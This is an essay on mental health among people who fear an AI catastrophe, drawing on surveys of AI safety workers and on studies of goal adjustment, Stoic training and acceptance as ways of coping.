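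Finishing a degree takes time whatever happens, but most of the benefit comes later, and only if a catastrophe doesn't come first. If the student thinks the chance of that catastrophe is 50%, the benefit has to be worth more than twice the time spent, and at 90%, more than ten times. Sabien's victory condition doesn't settle this, because the student could do their best either in college or out of it. His idea of fabricated options helps more. Leaving college to save the world may be a fabricated option, and so may the safe, predictable career that students once expected from a degree.

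Duleba comes closer to a direct answer. She would let the student grieve for that career, then advise against putting in all the work now for a reward decades away. She suggests an even mix of work and play from now on, and finding a point to life this week rather than after graduation. A student should probably stay if they enjoy their courses, but has much less reason to if they hate them and are holding out only for the salary.

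Ladish would presumably ask whether the degree leads to a way of avoiding the catastrophe. In 2022 Turner advised newcomers to master deep learning and the science of intelligence so that they would be ready for a breakthrough, and a good course can help with that. A student who shares Miller's anger might turn to campus organising, which is easier while enrolled. Yudkowsky would be suspicious of anyone whose reason for dropping out was that people do so in stories about the end of the world.

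Mayer, Valentine and Bloom focus less on the degree than on the student's state of mind when deciding. Bloom warns that depression makes people more pessimistic about everything, including doom. If a bad winter raises the student's estimate of doom from 50% to 90%, the degree has to be worth five times as much to justify the same two years. The student should wait until they can separate their forecast from their mood, and ask someone who isn't frightened to check their reasoning.

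Barak answered Mahajan in a comment on the post. He thought it extremely likely that Mahajan would live through his thirties and forties, and probably past 100, and he hoped Mahajan would still go to lectures, choosing them with care. People who read advanced material without working through the foundations can believe they understand it when they don't. In *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur* (2026), which Barak wrote after finding that many Harvard students weren't using coding agents, he urged students to learn the new tools as well. The advice about foundations is sound even for a student who rejects Barak's forecast, because alignment research also requires them.

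The student has options between leaving and carrying on exactly as before. Mahajan gave up lectures for research but doesn't say that he left university. Someone unsure of their own forecast could try the same for a semester, keeping the courses that teach them something, and see whether their research is any good before giving up the degree.

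## What is known about distress in AI safety, and does advice like this help?

The accounts of distress so far come from people who chose to write about it on a forum. A few surveys and reports from therapists cover more people, though not very rigorously. Those people complain more often about work than about death.

### What people in the field report

The most detailed figures come from Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org. In July 2026 he described his team's survey on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The respondents worked on existential risks such as AI, on animal welfare and on similar causes. Most were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out.

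Greenberg asked people to pick the psychological difficulties they faced in their work from a list. The median respondent picked six.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
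| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

About 52% said these difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Most were still functioning, though under a lot of strain.

These percentages are rough. Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the episode, put the sample at about 80. With 80 respondents, chance alone could easily shift a result near 50% by 11 percentage points in either direction:

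1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.11

That calculation requires a random sample, but these people chose to take part. People who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about it, while those who struggled most may already have left the field. The figures also combine people who fear extinction with people who work against factory farming, so we can't get the rate for AI safety alone from them.

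A smaller survey in Australia and New Zealand covered only AI safety. Of its 37 respondents, 17 worked in the field and 20 hoped to. Two thirds sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing the career, and two more people always did. About 83% had negative emotions such as self-doubt or fear of failure at least sometimes. Respondents also rated what was holding them back, on a scale from 0 to 5. A shortage of well-paid local jobs scored highest at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentors at 3.03.

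Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, has described six cases with the details changed. One man quit his job at an anti-ageing company because he expected AI either to kill everyone or to cure ageing, and he wondered whether to keep flossing. A woman frightened by the uncertainty saw a therapist who made her more anxious by treating her fear as irrational. The other four cases had more to do with careers and other people. A researcher had nobody nearby to talk to about AI, a student worked until he burned out, and a graduate got rejected everywhere he applied. A computer scientist who found the arguments for doom convincing began to doubt herself because eminent colleagues thought people who worried about it were weird. Ivanov chose these cases to illustrate different problems, so they don't show how common each one is.

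Greenberg gave a similar warning about therapists. In a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, anxious people weigh the evidence for and against their worry. He thinks this is unhelpful for someone who has already studied the evidence at length and concluded that the danger is real. It could help someone who adopted a high P(doom) from a forum without examining it.

### Is the cause doom, or the job?

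The prospect of extinction may not explain all of this distress. In a forum comment on Greenberg's survey, Zsolt Kelly Bene pointed out that young academics report similar problems. In one study of 302 Australian PhD students, 42% had frequent impostor thoughts. A review of nine studies estimated that 24% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms of depression. In a survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work.

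On this view, AI safety is hard on people for the same reasons as other ambitious careers, such as long hours, competition for status and uncertain prospects. Zsolt Kelly Bene accepted that fear of catastrophe plays some part, but called this explanation "flattering" to the people who give it. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot found the academic figures and the questions don't match. Ticking "hopelessness or depression" on a list is different from scoring highly on a test for depressive symptoms. The figures still show that distress at roughly these rates can arise without anyone expecting a catastrophe.

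Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion. Academia is badly paid, overcrowded and insecure, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. The commenter argued that if people in AI safety are just as distressed, thinking about catastrophe may be causing much of their distress.

But newcomers to AI safety often have little security either. Many begin with a fellowship lasting a few months, then have to apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. Zsolt Kelly Bene cited a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, compared with a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that identify themselves with AI safety. The staff estimate probably misses a few thousand people, and one person can hold several fellowships, but there are clearly many temporary positions. In one group of 18 fellows, three were unemployed five months after their extended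 fellowships ended.

This weakens the case for blaming the expectation of doom, but it doesn't prove that insecure work is the main cause. None of these surveys compared people with similar jobs but different P(doom), and vice versa, which researchers would need to do to find out. The two causes probably make each other worse. A postdoc who takes Sunday off may fall behind on a paper, while a safety researcher who does the same may feel that they are letting people die. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives."

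Some strain in AI work has causes other than beliefs about extinction or insecure contracts. *When Testing AI Tests Us* concerns red-teamers, who play malicious users to find out whether a model will produce harmful material. Playing that role can itself damage their mental health.

The surveys also leave out many of the people Sabien was writing for, because they cover only people who work on the problem or hope to. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on it, and a couple complained that they couldn't report in the survey that the work had improved their mental health. So people who expect doom but don't work on the problem might feel worse than these respondents. Or the work may help only some people, and those it doesn't help may leave before anybody surveys them.

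### Which problems could Sabien's advice reach?

The advice is most relevant to guilt. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she felt guilty about resting, partly because she liked to think she was one of the few people who could make a difference. She knew that a few extra hours a week wouldn't save the world. In Sabien's terms, the rescue she blamed herself for missing was a fabricated option. Greenberg asked her whether working 80 hours a week was really a moral requirement, and what purpose the guilt served. She may need to keep asking herself such questions for some time, since she had already accepted intellectually that she had limits and still felt guilty.

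Sabien's victory condition could also help with hopelessness, because it gives people something they can still achieve. It might ease impostor syndrome a little, because people who judge themselves on effort don't need to be as talented as their colleagues. Employers will still judge them on talent, however.

The advice is less clearly useful for the most common complaint, trouble switching off. That depends on whether a person's idea of their best includes stopping work for the day, and a perfectionist's might not. Adopting a new victory condition also wouldn't get anyone a friend or a permanent job. The graduate in Ivanov's account would still have to pay his bills, though he might find rejection less painful.

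### Letting go of a goal

No published study appears to have tested Sabien's own advice. The closest research is on what happens when people adjust goals that have become too difficult or impossible. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues distinguish giving up such a goal (disengagement) from taking up another (reengagement). The replacement can be a new goal, another route to the same broader aim, or a reduced version of the original.

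Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. Besides disengagement and reengagement, they looked at flexibility, a general willingness to change one's goals or methods. They reported relationships as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

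| | Distress | Wellbeing | Progress on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a goal | −0.12 | about 0 | −0.13 |
| Taking up another goal | −0.21 | 0.26 | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Being flexible in general | −0.27 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

People who gave up difficult goals were slightly less distressed, but their wellbeing was no greater and their physical and social functioning was slightly worse. Based on squared correlations, giving up a goal accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in distress. Taking up another goal accounts for a modest share of the variation in wellbeing, around 6.5%.

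Sabien's advice is more like taking up a new goal than simply giving one up, since he offers a replacement for the victory condition he asks people to drop. Riddell and colleagues note that people benefit most from a new goal when they can make progress on it. People can make progress on "Do the best I can" only if the standard they set is reasonable.

The correlations may overstate the effect of changing a goal, because happier people may find it easier to move on. Optimism, for example, had a correlation of 0.41 with taking up new goals. About 36% of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment, and the results were similar when only those studies were counted. Riddell and colleagues still rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Results varied widely between studies, and researchers may not have published studies that found weak effects.

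Wrosch and colleagues also warned that people suffer if they let go of a goal in their minds but keep working towards it, or stop working but stay attached to it. Sabien wants his readers to stay attached to preventing the catastrophe as well as working on it, so the warning applies mainly to a reader who privately gives up but keeps working. The correlations in the review can't establish how many of Sabien's readers would do this. Many of the studies also used questionnaires about how people usually respond when they have to give up a goal. Those findings may not apply here, because someone who can replace a lost career with another may find no substitute for the survival of their children.

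### Stoic training

Psychologists have also begun to test Stoicism as training. MacLellan's *Investigating the Impact of Stoicism For Those At Risk of Anxiety* describes a small online experiment with 45 people who worried a lot. The researchers randomly assigned them to Stoic training, Stoic training plus a demanding memory exercise, or a simple memory exercise for comparison. Over eight sessions, the Stoic groups read ancient texts, examined their unhelpful judgements and planned for difficulties they might face that day. They also reviewed what they had done well, done badly and left undone, which is very close to asking whether they had done their best.

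Rumination, the habit of dwelling on sad or hopeless thoughts, fell by 18% in one Stoic group and 13% in the other compared with the control group. People who did the Stoic training also reported a 15% rise in self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to cope. But the training had no statistically significant effect on anxiety. MacLellan acknowledges that the sample was small and that participants' engagement was patchy. Participants also did all the exercises as a package, so it is unclear how much the daily review contributed, if anything.

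A newer trial is closer to Sabien's case in one respect, because its participants had good reason to worry. Boostani, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of a Stoicism‐Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self‐Efficacy*, recruited 54 people in Iran on regular dialysis for kidney failure. They randomly assigned half to eight weeks of Stoic teaching, with a 20-minute podcast and an individual meeting each week. The other half received the podcasts after the study ended. Two people dropped out of each group.

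One month after the course, average distress had fallen from 15.2 to 10.2 on a 40-point scale in the Stoic group and risen from 13.7 to 15.2 in the control group. After adjusting for patients' initial scores, education and blood pressure, the estimated benefit was 4.75 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.9), so the true benefit could be large or hardly noticeable. Confidence in managing the illness also rose.

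Boostani and colleagues report an effect on distress of 0.35 standard deviations, which they class as small, but the final averages and spreads in the same paper imply a moderate effect of about 0.62. The lower number is probably mislabelled, because it matches a different statistic, the test's Z value divided by the square root of the sample size. For confidence in managing the illness, the final scores imply a large effect of about 1.1.

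The control group had no weekly meetings, so patients may have benefited from having someone to talk to rather than from Epictetus's teachings. They also knew which group they were in when they rated their own distress. Even if Stoicism did help, the result may not carry over to people who expect an AI catastrophe, because most of them have no influence over AI, whereas dialysis patients can do a lot for their own health by keeping to their diet and attending treatment.

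### Acceptance when the danger is real

Greenberg compares someone who fears extinction to a patient who will probably die within a year but might survive with the right treatment. He thinks the patient should accept that death is likely and still do everything possible to prevent it. He uses "acceptance" to mean no longer insisting that "this can't be happening", not approving of it or giving up. A patient in denial may skip the treatment and may also have to keep fighting off the same frightening thought.

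The comparison fits Sabien's position well, but Greenberg offered it as an illustration and had no trial of acceptance among people who expect doom. Trials of therapy for people with advanced cancer would be more relevant than studies of ordinary worriers, because those patients' fears are realistic too. But dying patients can usually take comfort in children, friends or work that will outlast them, and a therapy that relied on such comfort might not work for someone who expects human extinction.

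Greenberg also distinguishes acceptance from constantly checking on what one fears. A friend of his flies regularly but remains terrified, because he checks the weather obsessively and cancels if it looks doubtful. He learns that flying is safe if he checks, rather than that flying is safe. Reading every piece of AI news may keep fear going in a similar way, even though the danger from AI isn't imaginary. Greenberg suggests choosing a few reliable sources and ignoring the rest.

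For hopelessness, he recommends behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression in which people schedule activities they used to enjoy or find meaningful, even if they expect to get nothing out of them. They predict how much they will enjoy each activity, then compare that with how much they actually did. The treatment starts with what people do, whereas Sabien first asks them to change how they judge themselves, so it may suit readers like the commenter who agreed with Sabien but was still not okay.
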